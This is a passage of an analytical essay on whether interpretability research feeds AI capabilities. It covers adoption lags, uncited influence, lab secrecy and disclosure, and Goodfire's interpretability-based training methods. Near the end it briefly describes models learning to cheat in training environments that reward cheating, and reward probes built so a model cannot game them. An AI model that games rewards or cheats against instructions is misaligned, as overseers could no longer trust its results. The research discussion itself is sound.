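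The standard correction is to include the time spent waiting for findings that remain unused. Suppose we watch ten findings for four years, and three of them are first used after one, two and three years. The average of the known lags is two years. The corrected estimate divides the total waiting time, 34 years (6 for the used findings and 28 for the unused ones), by the three uses, which gives about 11 years. But this assumes that all ten will be used eventually. If the other seven never will be, 11 years is far too long, and we can't distinguish findings that will be used late from those that will never be used with only four years of data.

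Some findings are taken up much later than a constant yearly chance of uptake would suggest. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) searched the citation histories of 22 million papers for work that went largely unnoticed for years before attracting attention. It found no clear boundary between these papers and ordinary ones. One of its examples is the 1935 paper on quantum entanglement by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, whose citations rose sharply only in the 1990s. Citations don't measure industrial use, but a paper that nobody reads is unlikely to be used.

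Machine learning probably moves faster than the industries Mansfield studied. Researchers post papers and code online for free, and a developer can try an idea on a small model within days, without building a factory or waiting for a regulator. People often move between universities and companies, and AI agents that run experiments may shorten the lag further. All of this speeds up the work once somebody has thought of a use, but it does less for a finding with no obvious use. Such a finding may have to wait for a related discovery, as the modular-addition result waited for the study of GPT-2-XL. Even a ready-made component can take years to be adopted. The delta rule for linear attention reached Qwen3-Next four years and seven months after Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proposed it.

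## Chris Olah's work and influence that leaves no citation

When somebody eventually uses a component such as the delta rule, the model's code contains evidence of it. But research can also help capabilities by changing how people think. Someone who has read a good explanation of what happens inside a network may choose better experiments for years afterwards without citing or copying it. People who doubt the reassuring argument have pointed to Chris Olah's work as a likely source of this kind of influence.

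### The rocket analogy and the textbook

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a LessWrong post from October 2024, compared interpretability with the Apollo programme. The space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. The post argued that the US spent this much because landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. By analogy, safety researchers who study the internals of neural networks may be building tools that companies will use to find inefficiencies in their models. The evidence of actual uptake was thin, consisting of a remark by Hyena's designers that they had tested their design on interpretability benchmarks.

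Leo Gao replied in the comments that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. Gao added that a paper introducing a technique was not good evidence that the technique worked. Gao thought interpretability was popular because, unlike most alignment research, it offers well-defined projects with quick feedback.

Another commenter was willing to bet against Gao's claim, arguing that Olah's work had shaped how a huge number of people understood deep learning and had probably improved many decisions about capabilities. The commenter compared his work to *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook that many of the field's best contributors reportedly prefer. It is hard to name a machine learning advance that the book produced, but the commenter was confident that it had a real effect.

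Gao answered that companies driven by incentives tend to neglect benefits that are widely spread and hard to attribute, so an effect like the textbook's would not explain why they fund interpretability. Gao also said that the most important intuitions about capabilities seemed to come from elsewhere. Gao could not say much about the details, but asked for an example of interpretability work that had greatly affected such intuitions. The reply addressed the point about incentives but gave no example.

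Someone else raised the premise that "we would know" by asking how sure Gao was of knowing about training improvements that owed a lot to interpretability. Gao responded to the questioner's two examples, Hyena and Anthropic's steering vectors (directions researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour), but didn't answer the question itself. Gao did expect interpretability to start helping capabilities as it improved.

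Gao's reticence about details suggests that the testimony draws on experience inside a company. If it does, it is stronger evidence than outsiders' silence, because an insider can see methods that the company never publishes. Insiders have less of an advantage in detecting tacit influence, which even the person influenced may not notice.

### How much a textbook matters

The analogy is incomplete because, without *Linear Algebra Done Right*, its readers would have learned linear algebra from another textbook. The book's effect on machine learning is therefore only the difference between it and the next best one. In a separate argument about whether to publish interpretability research, a sceptic made the same point about Olah's explanation of backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, because a public Stanford course had a very similar explanation. The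 sceptic also thought that Olah's studies of image networks had not improved those networks, and that transformers had made the work on older recurrent networks largely irrelevant. The other side replied that the basic ideas carry over from one kind of network to another.

An effect could also go unobserved because it is small. Suppose Olah's articles made every AI researcher 0.1% more productive. Nobody would notice such a change in a colleague. If a researcher's output typically differs from the average by 50%, a study comparing readers with non-readers would need almost 4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. But the gain would also bring a year's progress forward by only about nine hours.

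A uniform gain of 5% would save about two and a half weeks a year, and a comparison with roughly 1,600 people in each group could detect it. Readers probably differ from non-readers in other ways, so even that study would be hard to interpret. Still, a diffuse influence too small to ever be detected is unlikely to matter much. The worrying possibility is a moderate effect that nobody has measured, or a large effect on a few people who make important design decisions.

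### A borrowed term

Uncited influence could spread through shared vocabulary, which does leave a trace. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives both models a "residual stream dimension of 2880". The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer for each token, and the dimension is its length.

Olah and other Anthropic researchers made the term "residual stream" standard in interpretability with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the December 2021 paper that first described induction heads. Targ, Almeida and Lyman had already used the term in 2016, in *Resnet in Resnet*, for one of two parallel paths through an image network. OpenAI cites no source for it, and few engineers would think to cite one.

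The word shows that somebody at OpenAI had picked up the field's terminology, perhaps from a colleague, but not that this improved the model. GPT-2 already had such a vector, and an engineer who calls its length the "model dimension" builds the same network.

A team's use of an interpretability term is weak evidence that its design drew on the field if teams that took nothing from the field also use the term often. Suppose 90% of teams that drew on interpretability use the term, and 70% of teams that didn't. If the probability that a team drew on the field was 20% beforehand, seeing the term would raise it to only 24%. A rarer term would be stronger evidence of contact with the field, but it still couldn't show a capability gain.

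One commenter noticed that people describe language models in terms borrowed from Olah's studies of image networks, where simple features such as edge detectors feed into more complex ones. That picture may well guide how some engineers think about layers, but it would count as uptake only if it led someone to a design they would not otherwise have chosen.

### The experiments nobody ran

Explanations can also help by ruling out options. In the 2019 discussion of Olah's views, a commenter divided researchers into theorists, who explain how models work, and experimenters, who improve them largely by trial and error. When theorists explain the current models, experimenters have fewer architectures and training settings to search through. They reach a better model sooner, though they may understand it no better than the last one. Hobbhahn and Chan also took this route seriously in *Should we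 publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, writing that a better understanding of networks often leads directly to new hypotheses for advancing capabilities.

If a team has 100 candidate designs and only one works, finding it by trying them in random order takes 50.5 attempts on average. An explanation that correctly rules out half of them cuts the average to 25.5. The team's paper will describe the design that worked and perhaps a few that didn't, but not the 50 that the team ruled out or why it ruled them out.

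But explanations can be wrong. If there is a 20% chance that the working design is in the rejected half, and the team tries that half only after exhausting the other, the search takes 35.5 attempts on average. At 50% the explanation saves no attempts on average, and above that it slows the team down. Gao thought that mechanistic understanding had historically underperformed as a research strategy in machine learning, and cited the Bitter Lesson. If so, we should be less confident that researchers' intuitions about networks, whoever they came from, shortened many searches.

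### Checkerboards in generated images

As of 2019, Olah's own best candidate for a capability success was *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016), which he wrote with Augustus Odena and Vincent Dumoulin. The paper explained why image-generating networks often covered their pictures with a faint checkerboard pattern.

An image generator typically starts with a coarse grid of numbers and enlarges it in stages. In a deconvolution layer, each number in the coarse grid adds a small patch to the finer one, and neighbouring patches can overlap. If the patches are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, the pixels along any row alternately receive one contribution and two. Columns behave the same way, so a pixel in the full image receives one, two or four contributions depending on its position. A network could learn weights that cancel this unevenness, but in practice networks struggled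 to.

One remedy is to make the patch width a multiple of the spacing. With patches four pixels wide and starting two pixels apart, every pixel away from the border is covered by the same number of patches. The other is to enlarge the grid by copying each value into its neighbours, then apply an ordinary convolution, which performs the same operation at every position. The published code of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, enlarges images in the second way.

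This finding looks useful and seems to have reached real models, but the case is modest. According to the article, roughly similar methods already worked well for increasing the resolution of photographs, so engineers might have adopted the fix anyway. Its explanation of the pattern also relied mainly on the arithmetic of the layer, much as Miller's did for softmax, and did not depend on decoding what a trained network had learned.

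Olah found it striking that the success had less to do with a traditional benchmark than with getting models to do what people intend. Someone looking for spillover in benchmark scores could therefore have missed it. The explanation is also easy to learn and pass on. An engineer who learned it from a course or a colleague would avoid uneven overlap out of habit, and might never have heard of the article.

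### What the laser builders could not learn from papers

Sociologists have studied how scientists pass on knowledge that does not appear in their publications. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and announced it two years later, after it was declassified. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to.

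Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. He gave one reason in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the wire to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) would stop the laser from working. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

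Even people with working lasers did not know everything that mattered. One laboratory gave others the equations for its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one group found impossibly difficult. Another group filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both worked. People twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed both times. Four of the 12 knowledge transfers that Collins mapped involved people moving for a long stay, such as a fellowship or a student placement.

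*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, makes a similar argument about a much larger project. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so documents cannot effectively store or transfer it. They wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to solve engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

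MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented if weapons design stopped and the designers trained no successors. A country that started again could not simply copy the old designs and would have to do some reinventing.

These studies help the critics of the reassuring argument less than one might expect, because they are about skills that publications fail to convey, while the textbook analogy is about publications that convey a great deal and get no credit. If the useful part of interpretability is a skill that people learn by working together, publishing a paper spreads less of it than critics fear, and hiring an interpretability researcher spreads more. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can download code and run it, whereas a laser had to be built. But researchers probably still learn from each other which experiment to try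 next, or when to distrust a result.

Collins also supplies something that the uptake debate badly needs, a measured detection rate. He found the seven laboratories by asking each one who else was building the laser. As a check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through grant applications and searched for papers citing the original articles:

| Method | Laboratories found, out of 7 |
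|---|---|
| Asking other laser builders | 7 |
| Grant applications | 4 |
| Questionnaire | 3 |
| Citation search | 1 |

A citation search therefore had a detection rate of about 0.14. At that rate, a search that finds nothing lowers a 20% probability of use only to 18%. The search was early, a year after the first journal article, and at least two of the laboratories had cited the original papers by the time Collins published. Others had published results obtained with the laser and cited only papers in other fields. Seven laboratories are a tiny sample, but an influence on somebody's intuition would be harder to find than their use of a physical machine, whose design they had no commercial or military reason to conceal.

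### Putting tacit influence to the test

Gao's request for an example was fair, because an influence that nobody can observe is compatible with any record. Someone could also claim unobserved influence for a popular blog or a helpful colleague. A critic who points out that tacit influence would leave no record has given no reason to believe in it. But the laser study shows that one kind of search may find influence that another misses.

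Interviews are a good place to start. Collins was studying a small group of people and recent events, and he had a clear test of success because each laser either worked or didn't. He also used visible differences between the lasers to ask detailed questions about who had learned what from whom. An interviewer could similarly ask the designers of an open-weight model why each layer has the form it does and which alternatives they rejected. Asking why those alternatives looked unpromising could help explain why some experiments were never run.

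Memory limits what such interviews can find. Collins quotes a physicist who said that many people forget within six months who suggested an idea. He also argues that people can't remember when they learned some things. A person might recall being taught to solve equations in a particular week, but not being taught to use symbols. Ideas also often pass between fields through slight acquaintances, whom a researcher is least likely to name. Fu and Dao did not mention induction heads when they discussed H3's origins in an interview, although their paper says that work on induction heads inspired its test tasks. Interviews can miss even a documented influence, so an interview that reveals no influence is also weak evidence that there was none.

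Two of the commenters who disagreed about publishing nearly agreed on a test. They imagined asking good machine learning engineers which ten things to read to get better at the job. The sceptic offered to bet at even odds that no interpretability piece by Olah would be among the ten most mentioned, and thought the true odds were closer to four to one. The other would bet on Olah only at odds that paid two to one. The sceptic therefore gave Olah about a 20% chance of making the list and the other gave him between a third and a half, so they disagreed less than the tone of the argument suggests.

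That survey would measure what engineers value, but Olah may have mainly influenced researchers who choose architectures. It would still be more informative than the observation that machine learning courses often assign Olah's articles. The sceptic thought teachers choose them because they are interesting and well presented. Courses also teach proofs that backpropagation is correct, which the sceptic thought did little to make anyone a better engineer.

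Asking researchers has already produced some evidence in a similar case. The commenter who defended Olah's influence had talked to a number of deep learning researchers who named the pseudonymous writer Gwern as an influence, although Gwern did not seem to be trying to advance capabilities. The sceptic doubted that Gwern explained even 0.1% of the variation in capabilities, and the commenter replied that almost no individual does. Both may be right, and their exchange shows that it is much easier to establish that someone had an influence than to establish how large it was.

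Acknowledgements are easier to collect, but they mostly express admiration. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei praises Olah as a pioneer, but that isn't evidence that Olah's work improved Anthropic's models. A useful acknowledgement would identify a decision that the work changed and what the team would otherwise have chosen.

Staff moves are a more promising source of evidence because they have dates. If a researcher leaves an interpretability team for one that designs or trains models, we can check whether the new team's choices changed afterwards, and whether teams without such a recruit made the same changes at the same time. Some commenters on the rocket analogy worried about this route, since interpretability projects also train people for ordinary machine learning jobs. A talented engineer would probably have helped the new team whatever they had worked on before, so the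 comparison has to allow for that. The comparison would also miss influence that doesn't depend on anyone changing teams. One commenter suspected that Anthropic's interpretability researchers felt drawn towards results that would excite their capabilities-focused colleagues. Another thought the team chose its own directions, and that the company shaped its work mainly through hiring and culture.

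## What laboratories publish and what they hold back

A researcher may know which finding led to a better model but be unable to publish that information, because the employer decides what its staff publish. The illustrative chain of probabilities used an invented 0.4 chance that a company would disclose its method. Reporting on Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, shows how a company can deliberately lower the actual chance through its policies.

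### DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind's aim was to stop competitors from benefiting.

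Some papers came out late, and others were never published. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists the kinds that DeepMind refused to publish: papers with sensitive information about Gemini, comparisons in which Gemini did badly and, in some cases, work exposing vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, because publishing it might have looked hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the unpublished work included weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer paper now, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

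When DeepMind blocks a paper because Gemini compares badly with a rival, outsiders learn less about Gemini's failures but don't miss a capability gain. When it blocks a paper because a competitor could use the technique, it hides what someone searching for uptake would want to find. An interpretability paper about a toy model would probably pass such a review, but one that explained how to make Gemini better probably would not.

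DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and still shared a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. Later reporting has mostly concerned how the change may have hurt DeepMind. Nolan obtained figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical staff work. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki tracked across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with the stricter rules. Rivals were also offering enormous pay packages, so the rules may explain only a small part of it. Still, researchers' careers depend on publishing, so a laboratory that forbids it entirely will struggle to keep some of them, which puts some limit on secrecy.

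### Delay and refusal

Refusing to publish papers can lower d, the probability that outsiders would have detected a use by now, much more than an embargo does. Suppose a company has used interpretability findings at a steady rate for four years, and its papers would normally reveal half of these uses immediately. A six-month embargo on every paper hides only the uses from the last six months, an eighth of the total, so d falls from 1/2 to 7/16. If the company instead refuses to publish half of the papers that would reveal a use, d falls permanently to 1/4.

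| Policy | d after 4 years | d after 10 years | Probability of use after 4 years of silence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 11% |
| Six-month embargo | 0.44 | 0.48 | 12% |
| Refusal of half the papers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 16% |

The embargo therefore barely weakens conclusions about old findings, but d is zero for any use in the last six months. Qwen's gate went from a paper to a large released model in four months, less than the length of the embargo, so a DeepMind finding could be running in a Gemini model before anyone outside the company had read about it. An adoption lag measured from the publication date would then be wrong.

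Outsiders who see no paper can't easily tell whether a laboratory has delayed publication or refused it. An embargo can also turn into a refusal without anyone deciding on it, if the authors change jobs or the result looks stale by the time they are allowed to submit it.

Companies also sometimes delay or omit the documents that accompany their models. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Google was late with its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it would not publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was not a frontier model. These documents mostly cover safety tests. But OpenAI acknowledged attention sinks in the model card for gpt-oss, so when a card is missing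 or very thin, outsiders lose one place where they might have learned that interpretability research had been used.

### Measures of disclosure

Most of what is public about DeepMind's rules comes from anonymous staff, and DeepMind is only one laboratory. The broadest attempt to measure openness across companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

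The 18-point drop compares different sets of companies on different questions. Wan and colleagues had rewritten the indicators, and four of the 13 companies they scored were new, all of which landed in the bottom half. Among companies with scores in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Google lost 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2, differences small enough that the new questions alone could explain them. The team had to gather the information itself for Anthropic and five others, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher. The evidence for a real decline in transparency is strong for Meta and Mistral, fairly good for OpenAI and weak for the rest.

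The index also doesn't measure d, because it covers the data and computing power behind a model, the model's properties and risks, and how people use it, rather than which research a design drew on. Alibaba is in the bottom half of the index, yet its adoption of Qwen's gate was among the easiest uses to detect, so a low score can go with a high d for architecture. The index is a better guide to training data, which the whole industry keeps secret and which leaves few traces in a released model.

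Companies now disclose even less about the most expensive systems. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, finds that developers no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of them, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that withholds parameter counts is also unlikely to disclose which ideas improved its training.

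In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a study of 317 AI "unicorns", start-ups worth at least a billion dollars. They found that 166 of them, or 52.4%, had never led a research paper. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* adds that 16 companies accounted for about 60% of the papers and 92% of the citations.

The study is weak evidence about uptake, even though its findings suggest an industry that hides its methods. It excludes Google, which isn't a start-up, so it provides no evidence about DeepMind. Many of the 317 companies probably build products on other firms' models and have no training methods to disclose. The companies that do train leading models also publish research, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which alone received 39.4% of all the citations. But citations accumulate over many years, so OpenAI's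 share partly reflects what it published when it was more open. Only eight of its roughly 4,500 staff had written five or more papers.

The subjects of a laboratory's papers matter more than their number. A laboratory can publish a hundred papers on safety tests and abandoned methods without describing how it trained its best model.

### Findings that nobody publishes

Laboratories lower d when they keep their uses of interpretability findings secret. If they withhold the findings themselves, the papers that outsiders can check are no longer a representative sample of what researchers have found.

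Some of this selection is deliberate, and safety-minded researchers have asked for it. By March 2023 Olah had explained that Anthropic considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe.

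Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, asked researchers to keep their work private to the extent that it gave them understanding that could significantly advance capabilities. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights and that closing it would hinder its growth, which he considered important. He also thought stopping open publication of direct capabilities research was much more urgent. But he expected that an interpretability field successful enough to matter for safety would first come across serious capability improvements, and would have to go private before it did. He hoped that researchers committed to not advancing capabilities would share freely with one another.

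An example shows how a working filter changes the public record. Suppose researchers make 100 findings. Ninety of them each have a 1% chance of producing a major capability gain if developers learn of them, and the other ten each have a 30% chance. Reviewers recognise eight of the ten riskier findings and withhold them.

| Group | Findings | Expected major gains if developers learn of them | Rate |
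|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 100 | 3.9 | 3.9% |
| Published | 92 | 1.5 | 1.6% |
| Withheld | 8 | 2.4 | 30% |

Even with perfect detection, someone who studied only the published findings would understate the risk of the whole field by a factor of more than two. The lower rate applies to a finding that has passed the same review, but not to one from a student who works alone and posts whatever turns up, because that student's next finding is drawn from all 100. A good record under careful review is therefore a reason to keep the review, but it offers little reassurance to people who publish without one.

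All this assumes that reviewers can recognise a risky finding. If they withheld eight findings at random, the published rate would stay at 3.9%, with no bias. There is no public evidence of how well Anthropic's reviewers recognise such findings. The company published its work on induction heads in 2022, and that finding has the clearest link to later architectures. But the reviewers may have foreseen the risk and judged the benefit to safety larger, so publishing the work doesn't show that they missed it.

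A company can withhold a finding from the public and still let its own engineers use it. If the company that kept back the eight findings used them itself and obtained half of the possible gains, that would add 1.2 major gains to the 1.5 expected from published work. Outsiders who detected every use of a published finding would still miss 44% of the total. No public evidence shows that Anthropic does this, but outsiders would have almost no way to detect it.

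Under Soares's forecast, the problem gets worse over time. If researchers follow his advice, they will stop publishing their work at about the point when it becomes useful for capabilities. The public record would then look much the same before and after that point, so anyone extrapolating from it would be wrongly reassured as the risk rose.

Some commenters on his post disagreed about the drawbacks of secrecy. One argued that interpretability consists partly of tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small things. This commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, in five years, everyone could easily look inside their models and did so. Another had seen only two papers in which interpretability led to capability advances in language models, both from the same laboratory. But this commenter had come to think that trial and error on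 larger models would become so expensive that developers might turn to interpretability for ideas. If they do, future uptake will be higher than the past rate suggests, regardless of the filters' effect.

### Reasons to advertise

Other incentives push in the opposite direction. Claiming a practical benefit can help academics win grants and jobs, and help companies attract customers and recruits. Hyena's designers exaggerated their debt to interpretability, and MIT HAN Lab described OpenAI's brief acknowledgement of its work in stronger terms than OpenAI had used. Goodfire publishes selectively and, because its business is interpretability, has an interest in showing that its methods work.

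Suppose 100 teams try to improve a small model with an interpretability finding. Ten get a real gain, and nine of the other 90 see an improvement that is only noise. If teams publish 80% of the apparent successes and 10% of the failures, the literature will contain about 15 successes and 8 failures. Readers would see a success rate of 65%, although only 10% of the teams got a real gain.

Defenders of the reassuring argument have a good reply to complaints about secrecy. Interpretability teams compete for money and computing power inside their companies and have often had to answer the charge that their work is useless. A major capability gain from that work would refute the charge, and a company could announce it in one sentence without revealing the method. Nobody has done so, which is some evidence that no such gain has occurred, and stronger evidence than silence from people who had no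 incentive to speak.

A company that presents interpretability as safety research has less reason to publicize any capability gains from it. If Anthropic announced that its circuits work had made its models much more capable, the news would please some investors, but it would also confirm the fears of people who think such work speeds up AI. A product team also has no reason to tell competitors which research proved useful.

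The two biases affect different kinds of use, so they don't cancel out. The urge to advertise adds small gains in experimental models to the public record, and some of those gains aren't real. Commercial secrecy keeps any large gains in leading models out of it. A list of published uses can therefore include gains that aren't real and omit the few uses that would matter most.

### IBM's unpublished attack

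How long a company can hide a valuable technique is easier to judge from a secret that later came out. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful way to attack ciphers of this type, called differential cryptanalysis:

1. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in the same chosen bits.
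2. The attacker compares the two outputs in each pair. In an ideal cipher, no output difference would be noticeably more common than the others.
3. If one difference turns up too often, the attacker can work out which values probably passed through the cipher's internal tables, and from those values infer parts of the secret key.

Biham and Shamir noticed that DES resisted the attack surprisingly well and that small changes to its design would have made it much weaker. The attack broke the original version of another cipher, FEAL, with only eight chosen messages, but needed about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion, to break DES.

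In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), reported that IBM had known of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the cipher to withstand it. After discussions with the National Security Agency, IBM kept its design considerations secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened the American advantage in cryptography.

IBM started using differential cryptanalysis in 1974, but someone searching the open literature in 1985 would have found no sign of it. Confirmation took 20 years. The cipher was public the whole time, including the tables that IBM had chosen to defeat the attack, but cryptographers could not recognise the tables' purpose until two of them had rediscovered the technique. Open weights have the same limit. Outsiders can see that a model contains an unusual component, but not that the company got the idea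 from an unpublished study of its earlier models.

The comparison overstates how well an AI company could keep such a secret. An intelligence agency wanted IBM to stay silent for national security reasons that lasted for decades. AI companies replace their models within months, so a training trick loses its commercial value much sooner and its owners have less reason to guard it. IBM also hid the technique itself, whereas most of the uptake debate concerns published findings. A competitor can read about induction heads and start experimenting with them without any leak. The IBM case is closest to the eight withheld findings in the example, which outsiders would have to rediscover before they could recognise a use.

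DES is also a famous case because the secret lasted so long and then came out. People forget secrets that leak within weeks and never hear of those that hold. One example proves that d can stay near zero for more than a decade, but not how often that happens.

### Staff who change employers

AI researchers are also leaving in large numbers for direct competitors, which IBM's cryptographers were not doing when the company kept its secret. Zeki found that 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three rivals: Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) and OpenAI (14%). Zeki compiled its figures from public information about 20,900 people at ten companies and may have missed some, but the pattern is clear enough. Nolan also reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, moved to OpenAI in June 2026.

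Staff moves can make uptake more common without making it much more visible, because the new employer has the same reasons for silence as the old one. If a DeepMind engineer tells colleagues at Anthropic that a certain finding improved Gemini, Anthropic may adopt it too, and outsiders still see nothing. The spread of secrets between laboratories therefore doesn't imply that d is high.

An unpublished use of interpretability research is more likely to come out if more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance per year of revealing it publicly. The chance that it comes out within three years is 78% (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰) if 50 people know, and 14% if only five do. Hundreds of engineers may know that a model contains a particular component, because they have to write code for it, but perhaps only two or three remember that the idea came from a paper on circuits.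 Leaks are therefore much more likely to reveal the component than its origin, and the claim that interpretability research contributed to it depends on the origin.

The calculation treats people as independent, but shared contracts and a shared fear of reprisal can silence them all together, just as blanket secrecy hides all findings together. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a clause in some British DeepMind contracts that forbids staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. In October 2026 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has since dropped the lifelong part for new employees, but existing contracts still contain it. The clause would not stop anyone from saying that an interpretability paper had improved Gemini, since that is not a criticism,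 but a former employee who is unsure what a contract allows may prefer to say nothing.

DeepMind's publication rules became public because staff talked to a newspaper. They mainly revealed that the rules existed and what kinds of paper the company blocked. People who feel that their employer is treating them unfairly have a motive to expose a policy like that, but few have a comparable motive to tell a journalist which paper gave somebody the idea for a better attention layer.

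## Goodfire and the deliberate use of interpretability in training

Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024, wants to make interpretability a routine part of how developers train models. If it succeeds, the record so far will be a poor guide to the future, because until recently few people were trying to do this on purpose. The company has money to try. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) lists Anthropic among Goodfire's investors, and in February 2026 the company announced that it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

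### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, sets out the company's programme in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath wants them to see what each piece of data would teach the model and choose which of those things it learns, an approach he calls intentional design.

His example is a text that solves maths problems in pirate speech. Training on many such texts makes a model better at maths, but it also makes the model talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. It then scores how strongly training on the text would change each feature:

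score = (1/T) Σₜ aₜ(v·gₜ)

T is the number of tokens, v is the feature's direction, and aₜ is the feature's activity at token t. The gradient at that token, gₜ, shows how changing the internal activity would change the model's error. A language model could read the labels of the high-scoring features and decide which changes to allow.

Enforcing the choice is harder. If engineers delete the pirate part of the gradient, the model learns pirate speech through other components. McGrath calls this fighting gradient descent and prefers methods that remove the pressure to learn the habit. One such method is inoculation prompting, which other researchers developed. If a training environment accidentally rewards cheating, developers tell the model that cheating is allowed there, so the model does not learn to cheat against instructions.

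McGrath hopes that intentional design will make models better aligned and able to learn from fewer examples. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Don't Fight Backprop*, he said that if a model learned from one example what used to take 100, developers could use 100 times as much computing power on each example and break even. With any smaller increase, they would get the same capability with less computing power overall. Goodfire is seeking this gain deliberately, but achieving it would still be a use of the earlier safety research behind its tools.

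### Rewards from a model's internal activity

The first demonstration tackled hallucinations, the false claims that language models make with apparent confidence. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely, needs a score for every response, and checking facts on the web is slow and expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's 12-billion-parameter open model:

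1. Gemma answered questions that call for long factual replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled Gemma's claims as supported or false.
2. The team trained one probe to locate claims from Gemma's internal activity and another to estimate whether each claim was false. Given one false claim and one supported claim, the second probe ranked them correctly 94% of the time.
3. When this probe flagged a claim, the model in training chose whether to keep, retract or correct it.
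4. Two more probes estimated whether the retraction or correction had worked. The reward was their score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model to earn higher rewards.

The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. The new model could raise its score only by writing different text, because changing its own internal activity had no direct effect on the probes.

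The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, mostly by inserting corrections into the model's answers rather than through changes to its weights. For every 100 false claims by the original Gemma, the trained model made 90 when it ran without the probes. Inserting corrections prevented another 35, partly because later claims no longer built on earlier mistakes, and the corrections resolved a further 13. The full system generated 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of about 31%.

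Probe-based rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had graded every response. The model made almost as many checkable claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so it did not improve merely by saying less. Nine of ten standard benchmark scores moved by a point or less, and the tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

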